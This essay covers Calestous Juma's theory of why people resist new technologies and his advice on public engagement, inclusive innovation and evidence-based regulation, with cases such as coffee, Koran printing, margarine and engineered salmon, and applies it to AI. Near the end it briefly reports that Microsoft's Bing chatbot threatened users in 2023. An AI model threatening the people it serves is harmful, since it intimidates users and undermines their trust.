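# Calestous Juma on governing new technologies: public engagement, regulation and scientific advice

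## Calestous Juma and his account of why people resist new technologies

Calestous Juma (1953–2017) was a Kenyan scholar of science and technology policy who taught at Harvard from 1999 until his death. He spent much of his career advising governments on how to introduce new technologies and handle the disputes that tend to follow. In his last book, *Innovation and Its Enemies: Why People Resist New Technologies* (2016), he set out a theory of why those disputes start, and his advice to governments is based on it.

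### From Port Victoria to Harvard

Juma grew up in Port Victoria, a Kenyan fishing village on Lake Victoria, in a house without electricity or running water. He was one of 14 children, most of whom died of malaria. According to Hassan (2018), in *Calestous Juma, 64, Dies; Sought Innovation in African Agriculture*, he was teaching science in Mombasa when he began writing letters to the *Daily Nation*, a Nairobi newspaper. He wrote so many that the paper hired him in 1978 as its first full-time science and environment correspondent. He then took a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Sussex. Clark, in *Royal Society Biographical Memoir*, traces to those years the evolutionary approach of Juma's later work on how technologies and institutions change together.

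In 1988 Juma founded the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, which he ran until 1995. It was the first pan-African institution devoted to applying science and technology to sustainable development, according to Times Higher Education's *Calestous Juma, 1953-2017*. His book *The Gene Hunters* (1989), on biotechnology and seeds, helped prepare the way for the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity, and he headed the convention's secretariat from 1995 to 1998. After moving to Harvard, he co-chaired African Union panels, including one on science, technology and innovation and a later one on emerging technologies.

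The puzzle behind the book came from Juma's work on the convention. As he told Overly in *Humans once opposed coffee and refrigeration*, he was overseeing negotiations on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s when he noticed that environmentalists opposed the crops, even though they had attacked pesticides for years and supporters said the crops could reduce pesticide use.

Juma had met similar resistance on a smaller scale when he helped design a cook stove for poor households. The stove had a clay lining instead of a metal cylinder, burned more efficiently and gave off less smoke. But the smoke had kept mosquitoes away, and villagers worried that metalworkers would lose their jobs. A later model used both metal and clay. "We miss this human element all the time," Juma said of the episode, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *The human element* (2017). Neither objection was foolish,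 since the designers had considered what users would gain but overlooked what they would give up.

### Nine controversies

Juma worked on the book for 16 years and launched it in July 2016 at a conference of the International Schumpeter Society in Montreal. The setting was apt because Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, gave the name "creative destruction" to the process by which new products and methods displace old ones, and Juma wanted to know how the people affected respond. He studied nine cases spanning about 600 years: coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, alternating current, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, transgenic crops and a genetically engineered salmon. Each chapter closes with lessons for policymakers, a feature that a reviewer for the Cato Institute singled out as valuable.

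Popoola (2017), in *Of old habits and new ideas*, complained that Juma never explains why he chose his nine cases, that he leaves out the birth-control pill, and that everything after coffee and printing is mostly about the United States. A bigger problem is that all nine are technologies that people fought over, and most of them won. Such cases can show how these fights go, but not how often a new technology provokes one or how often the objectors turn out to be right. Juma knew that some technologies had earned their bad names, and a chapter on one of them, such as asbestos, would have been useful. An interview with him in the newsletter of the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS, 2016) mentions asbestos and cigarettes, but as the standard by which people misjudge safer products.

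### Loss, and what makes it loom larger

Juma told Spooner in *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that people "resist loss", which may be of income, identity, worldview or power. He denied that they object to a technology because they don't understand it or merely because it is new. *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016), Harvard's press release for the book, includes his observation that concerns commonly come from well-informed people. He thought scientific evidence can make opposition worse if it doesn't address the loss. For example, a study showing that a rival app is safe does nothing for a taxi driver who fears for his income.

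Juma usually wrote of *perceived* loss, and he said that much concern comes from perception without concrete evidence. But some of the losses in his own examples were real. Jukeboxes put musicians out of work, and in Quartz's *What innovation and technological disruption really means for Africa*, he wrote that when Uber came to Kenya, the loss of livelihoods was "real and immediate" for the taxi drivers. So a perceived loss is best read as an expected one, which may or may not occur. In the same essay, he wrote that people fight a technology embedded in a business model that leaves them worse off, rather than the technology alone. Their main concern is usually their livelihoods, and they often add other complaints to strengthen their case.

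Juma told Overly that people react to a new product from the gut, because it challenges their outlook on the world, and collect their evidence afterwards. If a challenge to one's outlook counts as a loss, nearly any objection can be attributed to loss, and it becomes hard to say what would refute Juma's theory. The theory is strongest where somebody can identify what will be lost and who will miss it.

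Juma argued that three conditions make resistance grow. He described them in *Why do people resist new technologies?*, a World Economic Forum essay he wrote around the time of the book's launch.

- **Who gains and who bears the risk.** People resist more when they expect the benefits to go to a small group and the risks to fall on everyone. Juma thought this was why the public so often opposes technologies that large corporations promote. He expected more controversy in unequal societies for the same reason.
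- **When the effects arrive.** Risks that come soon, set against benefits that come late, are a hard sell. Promising a sceptical public that its grandchildren will be grateful does not help.
- **Whether the technology replaces people or extends what they can do.** Juma held that people will put up with clumsy, expensive machines of the extending kind.

The last condition, whether a technology augments people or replaces them, is the hardest to apply because the answer differs between those who gain and those who lose. Juma's example of a clumsy machine that people embraced is the early tractor, which offered little advantage over a horse. But he also pointed out that tractors reduced the need for farm labour, so the same machine extended what its owner could do and replaced the hired hand.

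### Four kinds of objection

Juma sorted the objections people raise to new technologies into four kinds, which *Why important innovations stall* summarises, though people seldom say outright that they are afraid of losing something. Some objections are intuitive, as when a new food disgusts people and they assume it threatens their health before anyone has tested it. Others come from vested interests. His example was the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, though he thought the popular picture of them was too simple and saw a clash between competing economic and moral outlooks. Intellectual objections are arguments of principle, such as the claim that factory robots are dehumanising or that nobody should manipulate nature. Psychological objections are the least distinct kind, and the example in the release is opposition to businesses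 that try to change how people think about health and nutrition. Juma also drew on well-known biases, especially the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Coffee met most of these reasons for resistance at once. It spread in the Middle East around the fifteenth century, partly because it kept imams awake for prayers. Islamic jurists argued over whether its stimulant effect counted as intoxication. According to a retelling of the chapter by FEE (2017), a free-market foundation, the jurist Muhamad al-Dhabani issued several fatwas in coffee's favour, on the principle that a product is permissible until someone expressly outlaws it. Bans were still imposed and lifted. Coffee houses had overtaken mosques as places to meet and talk, and rulers disliked what people might be saying in them. In Europe, Charles II of England issued a proclamation against coffee houses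 in 1675, and Sweden prohibited coffee imports five times between 1756 and 1817. Brewers, vintners and the East India Company, which sold tea, had reason to approve of such measures because coffee competed with their products. There were also rumours that coffee made people sterile.

Juma also noted that coffee caught on quickly where it had no good rival as a stimulant, but slowly in Germany, France and England, where people already had beer, wine and tea. He concluded that a technology that is overwhelmingly better than what came before will probably win "no matter what", as he told Overly. Incumbents can resist more effectively when the advantage is smaller.

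### Printing the Koran and the balance of power

Juma's clearest statement about power concerns the Ottoman Empire. He wrote in the World Economic Forum essay that Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened religious leaders' role as the source of cultural codes. Once print seemed likely to strengthen the rulers, they slowly went against the earlier fatwas, although the press itself had not changed much.

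Three economists worked out a version of this argument in mathematics. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, wanted to explain why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly and waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish. In their model a society produces a surplus S₀, and a new technology multiplies it by θ, where θ = 1 means that nobody uses the technology and θ* is its most productive use. The ruler takes a share of the surplus in tax. That share depends on how legitimate his subjects think him, and the technology may change this. His revenue is

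β₀S₀ · θ · e^(γθ)

where β₀ is his original share and γ measures the effect on legitimacy. Firearms helped the army that backed the sultan, so γ was positive and he gained twice over. If γ is only slightly negative (above −1/θ*), the larger surplus still outweighs the damage and the ruler allows free use. If γ lies between −1/θ* and −1, he does best by permitting some uses and forbidding others, with the limit at θ = −1/γ. Below −1 he suppresses the technology entirely. Suppose the best use of printing would triple the surplus and γ is −0.5: revenue then peaks at θ = 2, and the ruler stops there, though his subjects would be richer if he didn't. On this account sultans relented in the eighteenth century because they had found sources of legitimacy other than the clergy.

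Some of the history fits the model well. Early in that century, a group of Turkish diplomats proposed an Ottoman printing house, and one of them asked the head of the religious bureaucracy for a fatwa supporting it. The official agreed to secular books but kept Islamic texts for the scribes, who were protesting the threat to their livelihoods, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Islamic Word*. This is close to the model's middle case. Religious minorities had been printing in Istanbul for two centuries by then, though not always in peace. A 2009 Princeton University newsletter recounts how Janissaries, the sultan's infantry, destroyed a Greek press in 1628 because they considered it an innovation.

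The evidence that sultans banned printing is weak. The historian Kathryn Schwartz published a study of it in 2017, a year after Juma's book. *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) reports that she traced the story to a single European traveller and found no such ban in the surviving official documents. Her work on Cairo suggests another reason for the delay. The city already had a thriving industry of copyists, and people took up the press when it became useful to officials and profitable for printers.

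Her finding contradicts the claim of centuries of deliberate suppression, on which both Juma and the economists relied. The fatwa that reserved religious texts for scribes still supports a narrower claim, that those with authority can decide which uses of a technology go ahead. Juma's own lesson from coffee, that a good existing product is hard to displace even when nobody forbids the new one, may better explain the long delay before the fatwa.

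### Faster machines, the same people

Technology policy scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast laws and institutions adjust. Juma doesn't seem to have emphasized the phrase, but the idea runs through the book, as Adam Thierer noted in a 2016 review for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation. Juma argued that technology advances exponentially while political leaders continue to think linearly. His usual example was Uber, which had spread to cities around the world before most governments had worked out a response.

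Juma believed that the human side of the gap does not change. The economist Winton Bates criticized him for ignoring the more welcoming attitude to innovation that grew up in western Europe from about 300 years ago. In a reply beneath the review by Bates (2016), Juma wrote that public responses look "conserved" across all 600 years and that what has grown is the supply of technologies. He added, "We have not found a way to reprogram the amygdala, to simplify a little." His cases support part of this, since smears, health scares and appeals to tradition recur with little variation from coffee to transgenic crops. But Bates had also argued that those who stand to lose from innovation have been much less successful at blocking it since attitudes changed. Juma's reply does not rebut this point, which could hold even if people's fear has stayed the same.

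Juma hoped that better communication about risk would reduce distrust. Thierer warned in his review that if technologies keep arriving faster, each explanation will come late and the panics may never end.

Juma came to doubt how far his historical cases applied. In *Jobs and Robots*, a November 2017 essay in Scientific American, he called history "a poor guide for emerging trends". He wrote that robots were spreading faster than recorded music had, that their effects would travel through global supply chains, and that they were learning new tasks faster than workers could retrain. He still expected people to respond as they always had, but no longer assumed they would have time to adjust.

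### What he said about AI

Juma died on 15 December 2017, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his remarks on AI are brief. He opened his World Economic Forum essay with a disagreement between Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, and Eric Horvitz, the company's head of research. Gates agreed with Elon Musk that AI might be one of the biggest existential threats, and could not understand why people weren't more concerned. Horvitz disagreed. Juma did not say who was right. He told Spooner that AI would affect every aspect of human life and that the point was "not to oppose the technology but to find a new modus vivendi". He also took talk of building a "kill button" into AI products as a sign that technologists were starting to think about the social effects of their work.

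In the book's closing chapter, Juma asked political leaders to help balance the benefits and risks of automation. The passage on "catastrophic consequences" is about synthetic biology and gene editing, so his concern about AI seems to have been mostly about jobs and who would be left out. A theory based on winners and losers does not easily fit the danger that worried Gates and Musk, an existential catastrophe in which no one would win.

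Juma's advice to governments follows fairly directly from his theory. If people resist a technology because they expect to lose from it, changing what they stand to lose will do more than explaining the science again. He therefore wanted the public involved in decisions early and given a share in the gains, which he called inclusive innovation. Incumbents will present their interests as worries about safety, but some worries about safety are sound, so he wanted regulators to judge products by evidence of their actual effects and revise the rules as they learned more. Because leaders who expect change to be linear will keep being surprised, he wanted them to have scientific advisers close by and the courage to act on their advice.

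## Public engagement and a share in the gains for those who stand to lose

Juma avoided the phrase "equitable innovation" because he thought equality was hard to achieve. In an interview with the website Thought Economics, he described inclusive innovation more modestly, as engaging the wider society "in sharing the risks and benefits of new technologies". He supported it because he considered it a basic democratic principle and because he thought excluding people from the discussion was a poor way to win their support. These two reasons usually favour the same policies, but they can favour different ones when people have considered a technology and don't want it.

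In *Why Perceived Inequality Leads People to Resist Innovation*, Juma (2016) discussed a Pew study in which many Americans were wary of using brain implants and similar technologies to enhance healthy people. They seemed to want to protect human nature, but Juma thought they were also worried about who would get the advantage. He accepted that someone might hack an implant, but thought such security concerns were a convenient excuse for not addressing fairness. He also thought people might still expect unfairness even if regulation improved.

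### Five measures

In *Why important innovations stall*, Juma proposed five ways to make innovation more inclusive but gave no examples. His other writings and the history of technology provide some.

- Public institutions can train people in the new field. Juma, in *The New Harvest* (2015), described a Kenyan university's plans for a research centre on biopolymers, materials that can coat fertiliser so that it dissolves slowly. The centre would also teach farmers and firms how to make them.
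- Joint ventures can give incumbents or local firms a stake. Juma suggested in Quartz that Uber and Kenyan taxi services could share the market in this way. An older example is Fundación Chile, which the Chilean government and an American telephone company set up in the 1970s to find existing technologies and build local businesses on them.
- Owners of intellectual property can manage it fairly. Juma (1999), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Globalization*, suggested that when the public pays for research on disease genes, the results should be available to others on a non-exclusive basis. He also knew that permission may not be enough. A 1971 revision of the main copyright treaty let developing countries license foreign works for education, and they had made little use of it.
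- Market segmentation means using the technology for products that don't compete with existing ones. The Ottomans did something like this when they allowed secular books in print and left religious texts to the scribes. It did not satisfy the calligraphers, who put their inkstands and pencils in coffins and marched in protest, as Juma recounted in an essay reprinted as Khaosod English's *Innovation and Its Discontents* (2016).
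- Governments can support long-term technology partnerships. Dowd-Uribe and Rock (2023), in *Bridging the gap*, studied partnerships that bring privately held rights over crop technologies to African public institutions, which then develop genetically modified crops for small farmers.

Four of these measures help people take part in the new technology, and segmentation protects some of those who can't. None of them compensates people whose skills are no longer worth much, and this gap matters for AI.

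### Is inclusion compatible with creative destruction?

Winton Bates, the economist who had questioned Juma's account of public attitudes, also doubted that such measures could do much. Bates wrote that "smoke and mirrors" might make politicians look inclusive, but some people would still lose from innovations that benefit nearly everyone else. He thought the public tolerates those losses because it expects living standards to keep rising.

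Juma replied that inclusion and creative destruction are compatible, because disruption often results from the business model. His first example was the mobile phone in Africa, where cheap handsets and prepaid airtime made phones available to the poor from the start, even as mobile phones displaced an older technology. His second was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Firms such as DuPont, which stood to lose from the alternatives, took part in research to develop them, and an amendment promoted sharing the new technologies with developing countries.

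Mobile phones are a weaker example than they seem, because the business model included poor customers and the small traders who sold to them, while the incumbents who stood to lose were state landline monopolies. Juma wrote in Quartz that officials objected to phones because they feared losing revenue and the power to conduct surveillance. He also told Thought Economics that phones had been easy to adopt because they didn't compete with incumbent practices, which is hard to reconcile with his comment to Bates that they were disruptive "by any measure".

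The Montreal Protocol is a better test because DuPont was an incumbent with a lot to lose. But it was also a chemical company, so it had the skills to make the replacements.

Horse breeders had no comparable skills to offer tractor makers. In the essay that Khaosod English reprinted, Juma wrote that the breeders knew they could not improve horses as fast as engineers could improve tractors, so they campaigned to keep a place for the horse. The Horse Association of America pointed out that horses reproduce themselves while tractors depreciate, and it called the mule "the only fool-proof tractor ever built". Juma told Bates that the proposal for a niche came too late and that the tractor's advantage was too great. He conceded that in many fields inclusive innovation is "not a viable option".

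This is a large concession, because Juma thought opponents could not stop overwhelmingly superior technologies. If inclusion also tends to fail against these technologies, it is least available to the people most certain to lose.

Adam Thierer had the opposite worry, that inclusion would give incumbents too much. In his review for the Technology Liberation Front, he complained that Juma wrote in generalities and never explained how to include vested interests without giving them a veto. The five measures are more concrete than Thierer allowed, but his question is still unanswered. For example, a joint venture between Uber and the taxi companies would need the taxi companies to agree, and they might prefer to have Uber banned.

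The Montreal Protocol suggests a partial solution for those who stand to lose from a new technology. Governments agreed by treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and DuPont, which had a role in developing the replacements, shared in the gains but could not veto the change. This approach works for sharing benefits but helps less with Juma's other aim, sharing decisions, because people with a real say may reject the change.

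### Transgenic crops and who gets to decide

Juma's main example of exclusion was transgenic crops, which carry added genes, for example to resist insects. He told Spooner that much of the opposition in Africa came from "a deep feeling of being excluded from the technology", and that people rejected products developed without local input. Few African countries grew the crops. According to *The New Harvest*, Burkina Faso, Sudan and South Africa together planted about 3.3 million hectares in 2014, mostly in South Africa. This was less than 2% of the world total.

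Exclusion probably explains some of this, but not all. European countries have their own plant scientists and seed companies, yet only a few grew transgenic maize. Dowd-Uribe and Rock also treat access to privately held technology as one of several institutional constraints in Africa. A partnership could remove that constraint and still leave farmers without a crop they want.

Juma argued that people are more likely to accept a technology's risks if they have helped decide on its use. In *The New Harvest* he wanted the public to help assess technologies and design projects, partly so that more people would share the benefits. According to TWAS's *Innovation and Its Enemies*, he told researchers to bring in people who could benefit, such as farmers in a debate over genetically modified crops, because governments would otherwise hear only fearful voices. He also wanted researchers to involve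 existing industries that might lose out. He thought showing people the benefits of real products on the market mattered more than rebutting critics.

The last piece of advice is sensible for a product that is easy to withdraw. If a product is hard to withdraw, people who have to wait for it to reach the market may find that the main decision has already been made for them.

### What public education is for

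Juma called public education critical to how, and how fast, a society adopts new technologies. But he told Thought Economics that education cannot remove the fear of loss and may even have made people better at detecting what they stand to lose. The two statements are consistent unless the purpose of education is to make people agree.

Juma thought the purpose of public engagement was to make risk assessment better and more legitimate. A farmer who understands how a new seed works can ask who will own it and what happens if the crop fails. Her questions may improve the assessment, and she has more reason to trust the result, though she may still oppose the seed. He thought many education programmes alienated the public by treating concern as ignorance. He also wanted innovators to learn more, and in his essay on inequality he proposed teaching technology together with the humanities so that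 engineers would better understand how their inventions affect people, including those who often get left behind.

Thierer warns that explanations will always come too late, and he is right about campaigns that deal with one technology at a time. A general education in how to weigh risks would carry over from one technology to the next, but it could take a generation to have much effect.

*Why important innovations stall* describes the ultimate goal of public education as managing risk perception and fostering trust. This part of Juma's position is less comfortable, because trust is desirable only if the assessment deserves it, and a government can manage perceptions without improving anything.

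### Can the public say no?

In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy at Sussex, distinguishes three reasons for public engagement. The instrumental reason is to secure an outcome that somebody has already chosen, for example by building trust in a product. The substantive reason is to reach better outcomes, judged by widely shared values. The normative reason is that an open and accountable process is worth having, whatever it produces.

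All three kinds of reason for public engagement appear in Juma's work. His talk of a democratic principle is normative, and his wish for public input into project design is substantive, but his advice to scientists is mostly instrumental. He had also made up his mind about transgenic crops, the case he cared about most. In *Statement on Agricultural Biotechnology*, he wrote that he had long believed the risks to Africa of not adopting them exceeded any potential risks of adopting them.

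Stirling argues that the public should help choose the direction of innovation as well as its speed and safety. In *Towards innovation democracy?* (2014), he argues that technology can develop in many directions rather than along a single path, and that money spent on one is usually unavailable for another. In agriculture, researchers could put more effort into conventional breeding guided by genetic markers, or into breeding programmes run with farmers. Stirling thinks companies neglect some of these options because they offer less profit or weaker intellectual property. On this view, an African farmer who objects to a transgenic seed may be asking for different research, which a share in the seed company would not give her.

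Juma had some sympathy with this. He wrote in *The New Harvest* that conventional breeding and genetic modification were both good options and that farmers should be free to choose between them. But farmers can choose only from what someone has paid to develop. According to TWAS, Juma also complained that consultations designed by activists often turn to problems quite different from those the technology was meant to solve. Stirling, however, thinks a large part of the purpose of engagement is to ask whether the technology is meant to solve the right problem.

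Cochrane notes in *Enemies of Innovation* that Juma says little about choice. Opponents of genetically modified food want labels so that they can avoid it, and some want bans because the crops spread beyond the fields where farmers plant them. One person's decision to adopt a technology can therefore take away another's ability to refuse it. Juma told Thought Economics that he didn't assume society should always innovate, so he was not against refusal in principle, but the engagement he describes is mainly a way to win consent.

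Public engagement in Cambridge, Massachusetts, included the possibility of refusing a new technology. In 1976, Harvard and MIT scientists wanted to do experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the mayor called a public hearing and the city formed a review board. The research faced a complete ban if the board couldn't agree on rules acceptable to the city council. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, and scientists explained their plans to nonspecialists. In February 1977 the council allowed the research, with a biohazards committee and laboratory inspections that went beyond federal requirements. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

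This supports Juma's claim that people accept risks they have helped decide on. It is arguably better evidence than his own examples, because the city could have refused. But it is one favourable case, in a city with two leading universities. The process took about eight months, which is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### AI and jobs

By 2016 Juma was worried that machines were outpacing retraining, and he told Spooner that society would have to govern technologies differently as a result. In his essay that year on innovation's discontents, he thought it irrational to deny that some workers would be displaced as draft animals had been. He again proposed giving the likely losers ample opportunity to benefit from the new technology. But he admitted to Bates that inclusion had failed in the case of draft animals. Presumably workers are different because they can learn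 to use the machine or own part of it. Juma suggested in Quartz that the key might be broader access to the same technologies, through engineering education and open platforms.

In Quartz, Juma described a new study by the MIT researchers Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which estimated "large and robust negative effects of robots on employment and wages" in the United States. He noted that it seemed to contradict their 2016 study, which had concluded that automation makes it cheaper to produce things with human labour, and so discourages further automation and speeds up the creation of new, complex tasks.

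Juma accepted that new technologies create jobs as well as destroy them, and he expected this to continue. But he thought robots would enter every kind of work and that no region could keep them out. An estimate of how robots affect jobs and wages doesn't show whether machines learn faster than people retrain. Both studies also predate today's chatbots.

The right kind of help depends on how people lose out. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer people rather than by laying anyone off, a retraining scheme for laid-off workers would miss those affected. So would a negotiation with incumbents, since someone who was never hired has no job to protect and may not know that AI was a factor. Workers who lose a job and have to take another at lower pay are easier to identify. They might gain more from wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay, than from retraining. Juma's five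 measures don't include wage insurance or anything similar.

Access is the part of Juma's advice that has been most fully realised. Anyone with a phone can use a capable chatbot cheaply or for free, much as prepaid airtime once gave more people access to mobile networks. But as with mobile phones, this includes people as customers, so a call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot can use it but still loses her wage.

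### Public deliberation on AI

Citizens' panels are a current form of the engagement Juma recommended. One of Bates's objections was that the consumer, industry, environmental and union groups in engagement forums would protect their own interests at the expense of the wider public. Choosing panel members at random meets this objection because fewer of them have a position to defend.

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished its work on 21 November 2026. AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that the panel produced 23 recommendations after three months of deliberation, and that about 150 people attended the last of its three sessions. A Japanese version of the article adds that the organisers chose members at random from all 27 EU countries, and that more than 500 local events contributed to the wider process.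 AI was one of many topics, along with social media safety, media literacy, inequality and preparation for crises.

The panel gave its recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, and the Commission says they will inform its work on democratic resilience. Only two weeks have passed, so it is too early to expect any effect on decisions. The panel's design also limits its likely effect, because it could advise the Commission but no AI product or law depended on its agreement. The board in Cambridge, by contrast, met under threat of a ban.

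Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is trying to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a permanent and central part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It also wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to contribute to those decisions, which is close to Juma's principle. Whether those people could also reject a system would depend on the powers governments gave the assemblies.

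## Regulation that follows the evidence and can be revised

Juma's book suggests how regulators could test claims that a new product is unsafe, including claims from people who expect to lose from it.

### Hazard, risk and rigid laws

Juma started by distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is in actual use. A fast-growing engineered salmon is a hazard to wild salmon if the two can interbreed. If the engineered fish is sterile and lives in an indoor tank in Indiana, the risk is small.

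He then wanted regulators to compare the new product with whatever it would replace. In a passage that Bates quotes, Juma complained that regulators often look only at the new product's risks, when they should decide by comparing its risks and benefits with those of existing production. On this view, a regulator should compare an insect-resistant crop with the sprayed crop that farmers grow now, not with an imaginary risk-free crop.

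Juma also preferred flexible standards to rigid laws, and he wanted regulators to keep assessing a product's safety after its release. His main statement of this, on page 252 of the book, is ambiguous. As Thierer quotes it, Juma wrote that society needs a legal framework for hazards, but that it should not consist of "rigid laws whose adoption needs to be guided by evidence of harm". He may have meant that rigid laws are unsuitable for a mere hazard because legislators should pass them only with evidence of harm, or that the framework shouldn't have to wait for such evidence.

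Both readings lead to much the same policy. Regulators need evidence of harm to impose a ban, but they can set flexible standards without it, requiring tests or containment while the danger is only potential. Juma called this evidence-based regulation, a phrase easily misread as requiring regulators to wait until harm occurs.

### Margarine and refrigeration

Juma wanted to avoid laws like those passed against margarine. Congress began taxing margarine in 1886 and in 1902 set a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine coloured yellow. According to Thierer's review, the dairy industry persuaded five states to require pink dye in imitation butter, and other states required black packaging. Cochrane quotes Juma, who considered margarine one of the best examples of incumbents using legislation to "curtail or extinguish new technologies".

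Dyeing margarine pink gave consumers no information about its safety. The dairy industry also tried to suppress evidence that might have helped. According to the Cato Institute, it pressured the president of Iowa State College over a pamphlet on margarine's safety by the economist Theodore Schultz and colleagues. Regulators who want to follow the evidence therefore need sources that established industries can't suppress.

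Juma used refrigeration to show that "regulation can serve as a stimulus for innovation", as Cochrane quotes him. He credited regulation and new standards with many of the advances that gave consumers safe mechanical refrigeration. Early machines used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill if they leaked. A ban would mostly have protected the ice trade, whereas a safety standard lets engineers choose how to meet it and gives buyers a reason to trust the result.

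Later events are an even better argument for continuing to assess a product after release. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace the toxic gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. A regulator using Juma's comparison with the existing product would have approved them, and rightly, given what people knew then. In 1974 two chemists worked out that these substances could destroy the ozone layer, a danger the comparison would have missed because it covers only the risks that people know to look for.

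### Twenty years of review for a salmon

AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon, controlled by a DNA switch from another fish, the ocean pout. Its developer, AquaBounty, first asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in 1995, according to the University of Washington (2025). An advisory committee considered the fish in September 2010 (FDA, *AquAdvantage Salmon*). The agency approved it on 19 November 2015, after receiving more than two million public comments. It was the first genetically engineered animal that the United States approved as food. An import alert kept the eggs out of the country until 8 March 2019.

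The FDA did not cause all of the delay. AquaBounty submitted the last required study only in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon* (2015). But the FDA did not publish its guidance for engineered animals until January of that year, so for most of the period the company had no official guide to what it needed to prove. Some politicians also wanted to prolong the process. The Cato Institute cites Juma's book for a remark by the Alaska congressman Don Young: "If I can keep this up long enough, I can break that company."

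The FDA's review followed much of Juma's method. The agency compared the fish with ordinary salmon and found them as safe to eat. It also assessed how likely they were to escape, survive and breed, and concluded that the risk was very low because they were sterile females in land-based tanks behind several barriers. The approval required AquaBounty to report health problems and breaches of containment. However, none of the four environmental questions the agency lists is about whether tanks would do less damage than the sea pens used for ordinary farmed salmon, a possible benefit that Juma's comparison would have included.

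AquaBounty won approval for its salmon but could not keep producing it. The company sold its Indiana farm in July 2024. That December, AquaBounty (2024) announced that it was closing its last working farm and culling the remaining fish because it lacked the cash to continue. It sold its Canadian farms and the rights to the salmon in March 2025, and it no longer farms salmon, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year.

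The journalist Anna Clark (2025), in *The One That Got Away*, describes decades of backlash, boycotts and financial losses, as well as slow regulation. In its filing, AquaBounty emphasises the rising cost of a large farm in Ohio, where it stopped construction in June 2023. A quicker review would probably have saved money, but it would not have ended the boycotts or made the Ohio farm cheaper. The salmon's failure is therefore weak evidence that regulation made a good product fail, and no evidence that the fish was unsafe.

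### Safety rules that develop with the technology

Juma had recommended a similar approach to African governments almost a decade before his book. He and Ismail Serageldin, director of the Library of Alexandria, chaired an African Union biotechnology panel that released its report in August 2007. In the printed edition, *Freedom to Innovate*, Juma and Serageldin (2008) call for a "co-evolutionary approach", in which safety standards develop together with the technology. They write that in the past governments sometimes worked out the rules only after a product was on sale.

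The approach depends on expertise. The panel wanted African countries to build their own capacity to assess risks, so that people learning to use biotechnology would work alongside people learning to regulate it. It also wanted regulators to decide case by case. An engineered organism that stays in a laboratory needs different oversight from one that people will eat, yet some countries applied the same import rules to both.

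The panel thought regulation should not hinder innovation unless "the balance of evidence points to possible harm" to people or the environment. This is a fairly low threshold for intervention, because the harm need only be possible.

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a possible harm before scientists are certain about it. Strong versions allow a ban before anyone has shown harm. Juma and Serageldin describe European regulators as assuming that a product might be harmful until someone proves it safe, and American regulators as assuming the opposite. The salmon is an exception, because US law treats a new animal drug as unsafe until the FDA approves it, and the agency regulated the salmon's added DNA as a drug.

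The co-evolutionary approach responds to uncertainty by finding out more, usually while some controlled use goes ahead, whereas strong precaution requires stopping. The milder form of precaution, the principle only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, is compatible with everything Juma recommended. The panel also asked governments to consider the long-term consequences of not adopting a technology. Regulators can easily overlook these, since few people complain about lacking a product they have never used.

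Thierer complained that Juma never says where he would draw the line. He accepted that Juma wanted to avoid a full precautionary regime, but couldn't see what would prevent one. This is a fair criticism, because a flexible standard can work like a ban if the regulator keeps asking for more tests. Juma gave part of an answer by demanding evidence of harm for rigid laws but not for lighter measures. But he did not explain how much evidence is enough, who has to produce it, or whether these requirements change when the possible harm is enormous.

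### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Juma's distinction between hazard and risk applies well to AI. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what they could have learned without it, and whether they can buy the materials. A government might reduce the risk more by checking orders for biological materials than by restricting the model, and these checks would also guard against people who don't use AI.

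His comparison with existing products is harder to apply. AI researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, but Juma wanted to compare benefits as well. A general-purpose model doesn't replace any one product, so the choice of baseline is partly arbitrary. If regulators compare each model with the previous one, many small increases in risk could add up to a large increase that no single comparison reveals.

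Researchers have disagreed about how much evidence governments need before they act. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the existing evidence is biased, and that waiting for more can make it harder to get.

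Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

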